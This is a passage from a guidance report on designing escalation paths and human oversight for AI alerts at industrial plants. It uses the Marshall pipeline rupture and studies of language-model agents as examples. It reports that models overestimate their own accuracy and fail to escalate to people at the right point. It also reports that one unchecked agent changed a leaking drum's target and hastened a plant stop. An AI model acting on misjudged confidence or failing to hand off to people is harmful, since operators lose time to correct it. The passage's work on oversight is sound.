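A warning that one operator misses or misjudges can still prevent an accident if it reaches someone else in time. A well-designed alarm comes with a written response, but an alert from the reactor's AI monitor may not. The company therefore has to decide who deals with the alert, how long that person has to respond, and who hears about it next.

### What the alert should contain

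Suppose the cooling pump stops and the monitor detects the fault five minutes later. A message such as "anomaly score 0.87" would leave the operator to work out everything else. A more useful alert might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Cooling flow has dropped by more than half; the valve has not moved; temperature is rising |
| Likely fault | Cooling pump stopped (less likely: faulty flow meter) |
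| Confidence | About 9 in 100 alerts like this have been real |
| Time left | 10 minutes before the 8 bar alarm, 20 before the trip |
| First check | Read the separate flow gauge; if it is also low, start the standby pump |

The first check is the most useful item in the alert because the operator can do it before deciding whether to believe the alert. It should use an instrument that the monitor does not read, since a faulty flow meter would mislead both the monitor and the operator. Evidence against the diagnosis is also worth including. In *OperAItor*, the language model that diagnoses faults has to list evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, and checks that would distinguish between them.

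The confidence figure should come from the monitor's track record, because a model's own estimate may be badly wrong. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed decisions to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

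Estimates of the time left can also be too optimistic. *OperAItor* assumes that a reading will keep changing at its current rate, and warns that this is not a validated prediction. The reactor's pressure takes 15 minutes to rise from 6 to 8 bar. At that average rate it would reach 10 bar in another 15 minutes, but it takes only 10 because the reaction speeds up. The alert should use the time from the hazard study whenever that is shorter.

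### Who deals with the alert, and for how long

One named person should own the alert at any moment. On the reactor, each owner could have five minutes.

| Minutes after cooling fails | What happens if the cooling is still not restored |
|---|---|
| 5 | The alert appears on the reactor operator's screen, and the operator owns it |
| 10 | The software phones the shift supervisor, who takes over the alert while the operator keeps working on the fault |
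| 15 | The 8 bar alarm sounds, and the software phones the on-call process engineer |
| 20 | Whoever is dealing with the alert has the reactor stopped, even if nobody knows the cause |
| 25 | If nobody has acted, the safety function trips the reactor |

Like any other response, the escalation has to finish before the trip, which in this case comes 25 minutes after the fault. The monitor takes 5 minutes to detect the fault, three people in turn have 5 minutes each to respond, and the stop button takes 3 minutes to work. The total is 23 minutes, which leaves 2 to spare. If detection took 12 minutes, only 10 would be left for people, and the software should contact all three at once.

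If escalation started with the 8 bar alarm, there would be no time to contact a second and third person, because someone would have to press the stop button within 7 minutes.

If nobody answers the alert, the reactor relies on its trip. The company could let an unanswered alert cut the feed, but this would turn the monitor into active AI, and most of its alerts are false. If the trip is bypassed, the person standing in for it should receive the alert at minute 5 along with the operator.

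Alerts about slowly developing faults should have longer escalation timers. If the monitor reports possible scale blocking the cooling line, a maintenance engineer might have three days to inspect it before the alert goes to a manager. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a simple version of this for a particle detector. Critical alarms send messages to a coordinator's phone at any hour, while other alarms wait for business hours.

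The detector's critical alarms also go to the laboratory's dispatch desk, which has its own prioritised list of experts to call. A plant similarly needs to send critical alarms to someone outside the production chain of command. The shift supervisor is responsible for the day's output and has probably heard the operator's explanation before seeing any evidence. The process engineer should therefore report to a technical or safety manager and have the authority to order a stop.

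An outsider knows less about that day's operation and may order a stop that the crew could have avoided. Bringing in outsiders also does not guarantee a better decision, as engineers were at the Toledo meeting where the group decided against a shutdown. The engineer is most useful as an independent check, looking at the readings before hearing the crew's theory.

### When the alert can be closed

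The timers should keep running after someone acknowledges the alert. If the operator acknowledges it at minute 6 and then turns to a leaking pump, the supervisor still needs to know at minute 10. Whether the software sends the operator a reminder can reasonably depend on acknowledgement, but only evidence about the cooling should stop the escalation.

*Doberman* (2026) describes a control system for small and medium-sized physics experiments. If an alarm does not clear after repeated messages, the software raises the alarm's escalation level. This level determines whether messages go to the people on shift or to experts, and whether they arrive by e-mail, text or automated phone call.

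A warning can clear by itself while the fault remains. If the operator stops the feed for another reason, the reactor's readings may return to normal even though the pump is still broken. The owner should close the alert only when the separate gauge shows that cooling has returned, or when a check has shown that cooling never failed.

### The leak alarms at Marshall

When a pipeline ruptured at Marshall, Michigan, in July 2010, a warning passed through two analysts, several shift leads, a supervisor and a regional manager, and none of them recognised the rupture. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs the 17 hours after the rupture.

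Enbridge ran the line from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada. A computer model calculated the expected flow and pressure in each section and raised an alarm when too much oil was unaccounted for. The model was conventional hydraulic software, not AI, but it posed the same problem as an AI monitor. Operators did not know how to use its displays, so they relied on a specialist analyst to interpret its alarms.

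| Time | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5:58 p.m., 25 July | The pipe ruptures during a planned shutdown, and a leak alarm follows within five minutes | An analyst blames a vapour bubble in the pipe |
| 4:04 a.m., 26 July | The next shift restarts the line, and leak alarms return | A shift lead and a second analyst tell the operator to keep pumping; the line runs for about an hour |
| 6:35 a.m. | A shift lead phones the on-call supervisor | The supervisor tells the crew to try again |
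| 7:20 a.m. | Second restart, with more leak alarms | The operator stops the line after about half an hour |
| 10:16 a.m. | A third shift asks a regional manager whether to send someone to look | The manager sees no need and approves another restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker reports oil in a creek | The control centre closes the valves a minute later |

The line spilled about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) of crude oil, 81% of it pumped in during the two restarts. The cleanup had cost more than $767 million by 2012. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

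The first explanation was understandable. A vapour bubble, which engineers call column separation, does trigger such alarms, and the second analyst said it accounted for three of five calls in a typical shift. The alarm also cleared within minutes, and two operators told investigators that they stopped worrying once it did. It cleared because the model's leak alarms do so whenever a line shuts down and the oil stops flowing. The shift leads who took over that evening never heard about the alarm.

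By 5 a.m. the evidence of a leak was much stronger. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour only 71,000 gallons had reached the far end. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". The ground near Marshall was fairly flat, which made a vapour bubble unlikely, and past alarm records showed none there.

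Enbridge required staff to shut the line down if they could not resolve such an alarm in ten minutes. The company had adopted the limit after a 1991 rupture in Minnesota, when controllers also blamed column separation and kept pumping for over an hour. At Marshall, a shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed extra time to refill the pipe. One operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit.

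The staff did escalate, but each call brought in more authority and no independent evidence. The on-call supervisor lacked the technical knowledge to question the analyst and accepted his explanation. Nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether there was a leak. The analyst later said that it was the operator's job to judge the pressures and decide, while the operators waited for the analyst to tell them whether the alarm was real.

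The analyst's choice of words also affected who had to approve a restart. Under Enbridge's procedures, a restart after a "valid" alarm required approval from the on-call supervisor or regional management, but a restart after a "false" one did not. In this case the shift lead phoned the supervisor anyway, and the supervisor heard that the alarm was false.

People outside the control centre had doubts or evidence too. The operator of the terminal at the far end suspected a leak and told both the shift leads and the analyst, but was busy with other problems and did not pursue it. Residents had been reporting a strong smell to the emergency services since 9:25 p.m., but nobody passed their calls to Enbridge. The regional manager took the lack of calls as a good sign, saying "We haven't had any phone calls". A worker sent to walk the line could have established whether it was leaking.

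After the accident, Enbridge moved oversight of the control centre from its customer service vice president to its senior vice president of operations. The company also gave on-call managers specific questions to ask. The NTSB does not say that the old reporting line caused the failure.

A legal settlement between Enbridge and the US government then set out a stricter escalation path. The settlement, published by the US environmental regulator, EPA (2016), requires every leak alarm to sound at once for the operator, the analyst and a senior technical adviser. Anyone who has not acknowledged it after two minutes gets a text, e-mail or page. Recipients can mute the sound but cannot hide the alarm window, and the alarm sounds again after ten minutes. It stays active until the line is shut down to investigate or all three verify that they have explained the missing oil, confirmed the cause and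 ruled out a leak. A court approved the settlement in May 2017, according to EPA's *Enbridge Seventh Modification of Consent Decree* (2023).

The settlement also reverses the burden of proof. In 2010, staff needed convincing that there was a leak. According to Enbridge's *How do you monitor your crude oil pipeline system?*, the company now assumes that every alarm from its automated leak detection indicates a leak until staff conclusively prove otherwise.

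### When a call is worth making

Treating every warning as real makes sense when a missed fault can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company cannot wake an engineer for every odd reading. A simple rule is to escalate when:

probability of a real fault × harm the call would prevent > cost of the call

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive an equivalent threshold for when an AI agent should consult a person, and prove that it minimises expected cost if the probabilities are accurate.

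Suppose an unplanned reactor stop costs $22,000, and a call prevents the stop half the time when the fault is real. A call about a real fault then prevents $11,000 in losses on average. Phoning the supervisor costs $200 in lost time, and waking the engineer costs $1,000. The chances of a real fault below follow from the monitor's error rates and a second gauge that is right 95% of the time.

| What the operator knows | Chance of a real fault | Expected benefit of a call | Phone the supervisor? | Wake the engineer? |
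|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the alert | 9% | $990 | Yes | Just short of worthwhile |
| The second gauge also shows low flow | 64% | $7,040 | Yes | Yes |
| The second gauge shows normal flow | 0.5% | $55 | No | No |
| The second gauge shows normal flow, but the trip is bypassed | 0.5% | $1,250 | Yes | Yes |

The last row assumes that without the trip, a real fault would open the relief valve and cost $500,000, so a call that works half the time prevents $250,000 of harm on average. The same evidence can therefore justify a call on one day and not on another. Engineers should do these calculations in advance and build the results into the escalation path, so that nobody has to do them while the pressure is rising.

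At Marshall, sending a worker to look before the first restart was clearly worthwhile. If the check cost $1,000 and would have avoided just 1% of the cleanup bill in the event of a leak, it was worth doing as long as the chance of a leak was above about 1 in 7,700.

The rule treats the harm a call prevents as fixed, but that depends on who answers. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes this in a threshold for a junior AI agent that can call a senior one. When the only alternative is for the junior agent to settle the matter itself, calling is worthwhile if:

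(chance the senior is right − chance the junior is right) × cost of an error > cost of the call

If the operator is right 80% of the time, the engineer is right 95% of the time, and an error costs $22,000, calling the engineer is worth $3,300. If the engineer is half asleep, cannot see the readings and is right only 83% of the time, the call is worth $660, which is less than the cost of waking them. Giving the engineer access to the plant's readings from home may therefore help more than adding another person to the call list.

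The simple rule also omits the effect of a false call on later ones. Suppose each false call makes the engineer one percentage point less likely to answer during the following year, when eight real faults will need an answer. At $11,000 each, the lost answers cost $880 on average. The rule becomes:

p × $11,000 > $1,000 + (1 − p) × $880

Here p is the probability of a real fault. The threshold for waking the engineer rises from about 9% to about 16%, so an alert with no supporting evidence now clearly falls below it. The one-point loss is a guess, and a company would need to estimate its own loss from call records.

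The effect could be much larger. The monitor produces about 96 alerts a year, of which 8 are real. If every alert led to a call and the engineer behaved like most of Bliss's students, who answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, the engineer would answer fewer than one of the calls about the 8 real alerts. If the operator called only when the second gauge agreed, the engineer would get about 12 calls a year and respond to about 5 of the 8 real alerts.

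That model is pessimistic about engineers, who can ask questions before deciding whether to come in. But it shows why the first check should come before the first expensive call. As with needless stops, it does not justify reprimanding people for false calls.

### When agents receive the alarms

An AI agent can check every alert without getting tired or annoyed, so it might seem ideal as the first to receive them. *OperAItor* gives the most detailed account so far of language-model agents in that role. Researchers ran 20 scenarios on a simulated plant that makes acetone and separates it in a distillation column. Each scenario had one to three faults, such as a stopped pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that read too low.

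When a statistical monitor detects abnormal readings, the software ranks the likely faults, looks up the affected equipment in a plant database, and has a language model propose up to three commands. These commands can start a standby pump, reduce production or change a control target, but they cannot bypass a safety function. Depending on the test, the commands go straight to the plant or must first pass a check by a second call to the same model, fixed rules, a simulation, or both the rules and the simulation.

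The table gives the number of plant stops with agents, compared with 18 without them.

| Language model | No check | Second AI call | Fixed rules | Simulation | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, fewer decisions | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

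Even unchecked agents prevented many plant stops, mostly by starting a standby pump soon after the first one failed. The checks made a large difference for the weakest model and for GPT-5 nano when it kept intervening, but only a small one for the others. However, when a drum was leaking, one unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster and caused the plant to stop at about minute 23 instead of about minute 46.

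Each combination ran only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The simulation used for checking was a perfect copy of the plant, which no real site has.

Time is a more serious limitation. The researchers paused the plant while the agents made their decisions. Average decision times ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes, and the fastest fault stopped the plant about 7 minutes after it began, so a slow agent would have used up all the available time. On the reactor, the agent should have its own short time limit, perhaps one minute, after which the alert goes to the operator.

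In four scenarios the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action available to the agents could keep the plant within its limits. A separate analysis compared the possible actions and found that escalating was the right choice. In the main runs, however, the agents could choose to do nothing but had no command for calling a person. The experiment therefore measures how well agents recover from faults, but not whether they would ask for help in time.

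Tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest that AI models might not ask for help at the right point. Some models acted on their own judgement unless their accuracy fell to about 54%, while others still asked for help at 91%. A model's size did not predict which it would do. If an error is four times as bad as asking for help, a model should ask when its accuracy is below 75%. Telling GPT-5-mini how bad each outcome was and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. A small model trained to do the calculation step by step made almost no errors when the researchers told it how accurate its information was, but chose correctly only about 84% of the time without that figure.

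Newer models may do better, but a company does not need to rely on an agent's assessment of its own limits. A timer can call the operator if the cooling has not recovered within a set time, regardless of the agent's confidence. An agent's acknowledgement should not silence the horn, because the operator would then have no way of knowing there had been an alarm.

The operator also needs to know what the agent has already tried. If the agent has cut production and moved two control targets, the plant is no longer in the state the operator last saw. Hill and colleagues ask for smooth handovers between operators and experts, with reliable information on the state of the system, and an agent's handover should meet the same standard.

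People still have to handle the faults that the agent's permitted actions cannot fix, such as the condenser failures. They also have to inspect and repair equipment, and decide whether to stop the plant in a controlled way before a safety function stops it abruptly. As Bainbridge found with earlier automation, people are left with the harder cases, and here they also have less time left to handle them.

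### Filtering alerts before a person sees them

A company could use a second AI only to discard alerts that it judges false. The case for this is strongest where operators have stopped answering alerts. Suppose the filter discards 90% of false alerts and 5% of real ones. Over ten years, it would reduce the reactor monitor's false alerts from about 875 to 88, but would also discard 4 of about 83 real alerts.

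If the operators already check every alert, the filter saves them time but leaves four more faults without an early warning. If they respond to only half of the alerts, they catch about 42 of the 83 real ones. With the filter, they would see few false alerts, so they might respond to 90% of the alerts and catch 71 real ones. The company should find out how many alerts its operators act on before buying a filter.

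At Marshall, the analysts were in effect a human filter between the model and the operators, and that filter failed. An AI trained on their past verdicts would have learned that leak alarms usually mean column separation or faulty instruments, and would probably have dismissed these alarms too. Industry guidance quoted by the NTSB calls automatic evaluation of an alarm's cause "desirable", but also warns against assuming that a new alarm has the same cause as earlier ones.

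A second AI may also repeat the mistakes of the first. In *OperAItor*, having a model review its own proposals increased the number of plant stops in two of the five sets of runs. A filter that reads a different sensor is probably more useful than one that reads the same data with a different model.

The filter should not be able to discard certain warnings. Enbridge's settlement with EPA lets the company adjust its leak alarms to reduce false ones, but sets limits it may not relax. In steady running, for example, the system must always raise an alarm if it cannot account for 30% of the oil over five minutes or 3% over 24 hours. On the reactor, the filter could be barred from discarding any alert when the cooling flow is below half its normal value or the trip is bypassed.

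A safer design sorts alerts instead of deleting them. The filter puts the most likely faults at the top of the screen and moves the rest to a list that an engineer reviews each week. The weekly review can catch a warning about scale in a cooling line that the filter ranked too low, because scale takes weeks to cause problems, but it would come too late for a warning about a stopped pump.

### Finding out whether the path works

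An escalation path can seem sound as written but still send messages to the phone of someone who no longer works at the plant. Calculating three measures every month helps reveal such problems.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswered share | Alerts that nobody took up before the timer ran out, divided by all alerts | A high share at one step or on one shift |
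| Time to decision | Time from the alert until someone restores the cooling or shows that it never failed | Any case longer than 15 minutes |
| Later-confirmed dismissals | Dismissed alerts for which a real fault turned up within 30 days, divided by all dismissed alerts | Any case at all |

The measures need to be read together, because people can improve the first two by dismissing alerts quickly. At Marshall, the analyst explained the first leak alarm within minutes. Only a count of wrong dismissals would have exposed the error, and by then the oil was in the river. The count also depends on someone looking for faults after a dismissal, so a site that never inspects its cooling line will have a low count even if its dismissals were wrong.

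Real faults are too rare to test the escalation path properly. If the path fails one time in ten and the monitor detects eight real faults a year, there is a 43% chance that it will work every time that year and the problem will go unnoticed. Forty unannounced test alerts would reduce the chance of missing the problem to about 1.5%. The tests should include nights and weekends, and some should continue until the last person on the list answers. Once staff have responded, they must be able to tell quickly that an alert was a test, or the tests will become another source of false calls.

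Someone outside the control room should see the results. Enbridge (2018) attached a report on its leak alarms to one of its half-yearly reports to the US authorities. That half-yearly report also had a section on independent verification that the company was complying with the settlement.

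## How well operators judge advice from AI

Even when an alert reaches the right person in time, that person can make the wrong decision. Suppose the reactor's AI also recommends changes to the feed. The operator might follow bad advice to raise the feed or reject good advice to cut it.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow bad advice without adequate checking. It also includes missing a fault because the AI did not flag it, since an operator can easily take the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. The opposite error is rejecting good advice. Measures against one error can increase the other. For example, training that makes operators more suspicious of the AI will probably also lead them to reject more of its good advice.

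### Why the override rate is not enough

Suppose two crews each receive 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and each crew overrides 10.

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operators followed it | Crew A: 90; Crew B: 80 | Crew A: 0; Crew B: 10 (automation bias) |
| Operators overrode it | Crew A: 0; Crew B: 10 (wrongful rejection) | Crew A: 10; Crew B: 0 |

Crew A and Crew B each overrode 10% of the AI's recommendations. Crew A made no mistakes, while Crew B made 20 and would have done better to follow every recommendation.

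The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate could mean that the officers trusted a good tool or that they stopped thinking about a poor one.

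Two other rates are more useful: the share of bad advice that operators catch and the share of good advice that they reject. A realistic crew might catch 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations and reject 9 of the 90 right ones. It would make 11 mistakes, one more than if it had simply obeyed the AI. Its overrides are still worthwhile if:

share of advice that is wrong × share of it caught × harm of following it > share of advice that is right × share of it rejected × harm of rejecting it

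For this crew, the condition holds if following bad advice does at least 1.1 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. If the AI improves until 99% of its advice is right and the crew's habits stay the same, following bad advice has to do about 12 times as much harm. Raising the feed during a cooling failure could easily do 12 times as much harm as losing production unnecessarily. For advice on saving steam, the crew might do better to follow the AI.

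To calculate these rates, a company has to find out which advice was right. This is hardest for advice that operators overrode, because nobody sees what would have happened if they had followed it. Engineers can replay some of those cases on a simulator. They should also review a sample of the advice that operators followed, because they will never find automation bias by reviewing only overrides.

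### The Turin and Dublin experiments

Researchers at the Polytechnic University of Turin and Technological University Dublin tested AI advice in a simulated control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the set-up. The simulated plant made formaldehyde from methanol and had 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and the researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

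- The first group had paper procedures and alarms in no order of importance.
- The second had paper procedures and alarms colour-coded by priority.
- The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures.
- The fourth had all the third group's tools and an AI adviser.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI adviser that combined two models. One used expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations to detect a fault and choose the steps to correct it. The other had learned by trial and error which control settings would bring the plant back to normal. Participants saw a shortened procedure with a specific value to set that changed with the state of the plant, and they decided whether to follow it.

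Each participant faced three faults. In the first, the pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant also had to hold back the methanol pump. The third fault affected the cooling and set off an alarm flood. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a field operator repaired the fault.

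*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed results from 87 participants. The table compares the group that had the AI with the group that had the same screens without it.

| Fault | Difficulty | Significant differences with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | Low | Faster reaction and recovery; fewer alarms |
| Nitrogen supply | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery; more accurate settings; fewer alarms; milder consequences |
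| Reactor cooling, with an alarm flood | High | More alarms acknowledged |

The gains in speed are convincing, since chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand. The share of participants who failed did not drop significantly for any of the three faults, though almost everyone dealt with the first one anyway.

In the alarm flood, where help mattered most, the researchers' two statistical models give conflicting results about the AI. The table gives each model's estimate of the chance of success.

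| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Paper procedures, unprioritised alarms | 22% | 31% |
| Paper procedures, prioritised alarms | 52% | 38% |
| On-screen procedures, prioritised alarms | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The AI group ranks first in the logistic regression, but the model has a single coefficient for the type of support across all three faults, so it is poorly suited to detecting support that helps with an easy fault and hinders with a hard one. The Bayesian network can detect this, but with 21 people in the AI group, a difference of five percentage points amounts to one person. The results show no clear benefit from the AI in the flood.

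Prioritising the alarms reduced failures in the flood (p = 0.034), but the researchers ran about 30 tests on each pair of groups, so one or two results this strong would probably appear by chance. Even so, a company with badly organised alarms should probably fix them before buying an AI adviser.

### Workload, awareness and ignored advice

Abbas and colleagues compared 47 students with and without the AI on the same simulated plant. Those with the AI reported a lower workload overall, but in the alarm flood their workload rose and their settings became less accurate.

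The effect on awareness is less clear. The researchers measured participants' understanding of the situation with a questionnaire and with questions during the task. The detailed results show lower awareness in the AI group, but the abstract and conclusion report higher awareness. The detailed results are more persuasive because eye tracking also showed that participants with the AI looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures. An operator who watches the advice instead of the plant may respond faster but be less likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

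In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues report that many participants hardly used the AI. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read them. Several did not notice its suggestions at first. Others tried to follow the procedure and the AI together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The AI's steps were mostly a shortened version of the same procedure, so marking the omitted steps on the screen and explaining why they were left out might have prevented some of this.

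Most of these were wrongful rejections, because the researchers designed the AI's advice to be the best available. Participants who stayed closer to the recommended values recovered faster, as expected with good advice. The researchers did not test how participants would respond to bad advice, so we can't estimate automation bias from these experiments.

The choice of participants also limits what a plant can conclude. They were students with an hour of training and about an hour of scenarios, in which a mistake could not hurt anyone. Students may gain more from step-by-step advice than operators who already know the steps. They also had no time to become complacent. An operator who has seen the AI give good advice every day for two years may check it much less carefully than someone who has just started using it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they need larger groups and real operators.

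### Predicting a wrong response

Amazu and colleagues also used the 2025 analysis to test whether data a plant already records could predict a failed response, without operators wearing eye trackers or sensors. Their models used the number of alarms, alarms acknowledged and screens opened, the response time, the type of fault and the type of support.

The better model classified 89.5% of cases correctly and identified 77.8% of the failures. A model that always predicted success would have been right about 72% of the time. The number of alarms and the type of fault were the best predictors. Participants' initial reaction times were of no use, which is a reason not to judge operators by how quickly they react.

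The researchers counted alarms and actions over the whole scenario, so the model mostly shows that good responses can be told from bad ones in the log afterwards. A supervisor needs the warning while there is still time to help. Abbas and colleagues came closer with a model that processed the log second by second, and they reported 95.8% accuracy in the alarm flood. They worked out which of the model's states meant failure by comparing its output with participants who had already failed, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

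If such a model worked, a plant could use it to send a second operator to help. Using it to rate individual operators would be a mistake, because its strongest predictors describe the situation they faced.

### Bad advice and evidence from outside the plant

Hospitals provide better evidence on automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations did more harm when they came with a simple, readable explanation, which suggests that an explanation can make bad advice more convincing. At the reactor, giving the operator a reading they can check is safer than giving them a fluent explanation of the AI's advice.

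A 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre involved 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from an AI that wasn't designed to be fair. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests first. An operator under pressure to keep production up might likewise accept advice to continue more readily than advice to stop.

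The industrial evidence is more limited. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment on nuclear plant procedures in which a support system cut both errors and decision time by 25%, but its 32 participants were also graduate students. The account of the Port Arthur refinery pilot mentions warnings that operators acted on, but not how many good warnings they rejected or bad ones they followed. None of these studies supports a figure for how well experienced operators judge AI advice in production, maintenance or energy control.

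### Can human oversight give false security?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make things worse. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, many of which allow a government to use a risky algorithm if a person can overrule it. According to Green, most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The requirement therefore makes the algorithm acceptable without making it safe, and agencies and vendors can pass responsibility for its errors to the person overseeing it.

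The EDPS similarly warned in 2025 that an organisation may put off testing and improving a weak system because it expects staff to catch the errors. It also gave an example of staff whose authority was mainly nominal. Advisers in Polish job centres could overrule a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

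Green's evidence comes mostly from government, where an official may never learn whether a decision was right. A reactor operator can often check a second gauge within a minute, and the trip will act even if both the operator and the AI are wrong. But Green's argument still applies fully when a company uses the operator's presence to justify installing a poor AI or leaving out a trip.

Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, asks why the overseer has to be human, and suggests using a machine wherever it is faster, more reliable, cheaper and more precise. The reactor's trip, for example, already responds to high pressure without a person. People are more useful when the right response depends on a judgment that engineers could not reduce to a rule, such as which of two disagreeing sensors to believe.

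Defenders of human oversight reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. The EDPS draws on research that says oversight works only if people have the means to intervene, the information to judge the system's output, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS adds that they also need enough time, training and expertise. For the reactor, operators would need a separate flow gauge, several minutes to read it, practice in recognising bad advice, and a supervisor who does not punish a reasonable override.

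This reply is plausible but hard to disprove, because after any failure someone can say that one of the conditions was missing. A company should therefore test operators directly before relying on them to catch the AI's errors. It can give them a mixture of right and wrong advice on a simulator and count how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Green similarly proposes that agencies produce evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. He also wants the public to review and approve that evidence, which would be unusual for a plant's control software, though a safety regulator could do it.

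Some methods may reduce automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which people relied on a system less blindly after seeing its failures during training. It also suggests that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, which suits slow problems. An engineer could study the trend in cooling flow before opening the AI's diagnosis of scale in the line, but an operator with a stopped pump has no time for this. In airport security, software tests screeners by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images and immediately tells them whether they found the threats. A plant should run tests that involve wrong advice only in a simulator, because an operator might act on the advice.

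### Keeping the ability to run without AI

Operators can overrule an AI with confidence only if they know what to do instead, and they get less practice at this as the AI does more of the work. CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to maintain operators' manual skills and train them to check AI output against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. The EDPS attributes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 partly to pilots who relied on automation and had too little training to fly by hand when the automation failed.

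Operators who rely on an AI monitor may become slower at finding a fault from the ordinary readings, and those who work with active AI may forget how the process responds when they move a valve. New staff may never have learned either skill. A company can test both with drills, such as these for the reactor. The limits are examples.

| What the drill removes | Where | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
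| The AI monitor | Simulator | Find and correct a cooling failure from the ordinary readings and alarms | Pressure stops rising before the 10 bar trip |
| The AI that adjusts the cooling valve | Running plant, in steady conditions | Run a full shift on the ordinary control system | Pressure stays within 0.3 bar of its target |
| The AI and the automatic cooling control | Simulator | Control the cooling valve by hand for 30 minutes | Pressure stays below 7 bar |

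During the drill on the running plant, the trip should stay in service and a supervisor should be able to end the exercise. The drill should last at least one shift and include a handover, so that the incoming crew has to work out the state of the plant without the AI's summary. Some drills should take place at night, and the newest operators should take part. The company should also run the drills before it installs the AI, or it will not know whether a later poor result is due to lost skill.

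Running a plant like Fadhili without the AI for one 12-hour drill a month would cost about 1.6% of the AI's yearly savings in steam and amine. Managers may object to the expense, but it is small if the alternative is finding out during a real failure that nobody can run the unit.

A few successful drills are weak evidence of crews' skill, because even if crews pass ten out of ten, their true failure rate could still be as high as about one in four. The time each crew takes to steady the plant is more informative than a pass or fail, because it can show skill declining before anyone fails.

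Some processes may become too complex for even a well-practised crew to run well without AI. The company can then plan to stop the plant whenever the AI fails. This plan is sound if the stop sequence does not depend on the AI and operators can start the sequence without asking permission.

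## What a written record of an override or dismissed alarm must contain

A company can check whether its operators were right to overrule the automation only if someone recorded enough information at the time. The ordinary alarm log rarely contains enough, because a dismissal usually looks the same as any other acknowledgement. At Kuraray, a single acknowledgement covered every active alarm, according to the CSB, so it did not show that anyone had read a particular one.

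### The fields of a usable record

| Field | Who fills it in | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the alert, the decision and the entry | Software | To see how long the operator had, and whether they gave the reason before they knew the outcome |
| Person | Software, from an individual login | To ask the right person what happened |
| What the system showed and recommended | Software | To judge the decision by what was on the screen |
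| Version and confidence | Software | To reproduce the alert, because an updated model may treat the same readings differently |
| Decision | Operator | To tell a dismissal from an acknowledgement |
| Reason | Operator | To have a claim about the plant that an inspection could contradict |
| Evidence checked | Operator | To tell a check from a guess |
| Compensating measures | Operator | To know what protects the plant in the meantime |
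| Expiry | Operator, up to a fixed maximum | To know when someone must look again |
| Reviewer | Reviewer | To know whether anyone else has examined the decision |
| Outcome | Reviewer, after an inspection | To learn whether the reason was correct |

Software should fill in as much of the record as it can, so that operators don't spend time copying numbers from one screen to another. It should also save the trends for the hour before the decision. After an accident, a slow drop in flow looks obvious to anyone who knows what to look for, and the saved trends are the best protection against judging the operator with hindsight.

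The outcome field is the most likely to stay empty, because the operator has usually gone home by the time anyone knows the outcome. The software can keep each entry on a list of open cases until someone records the outcome.

### Two entries for the same alert

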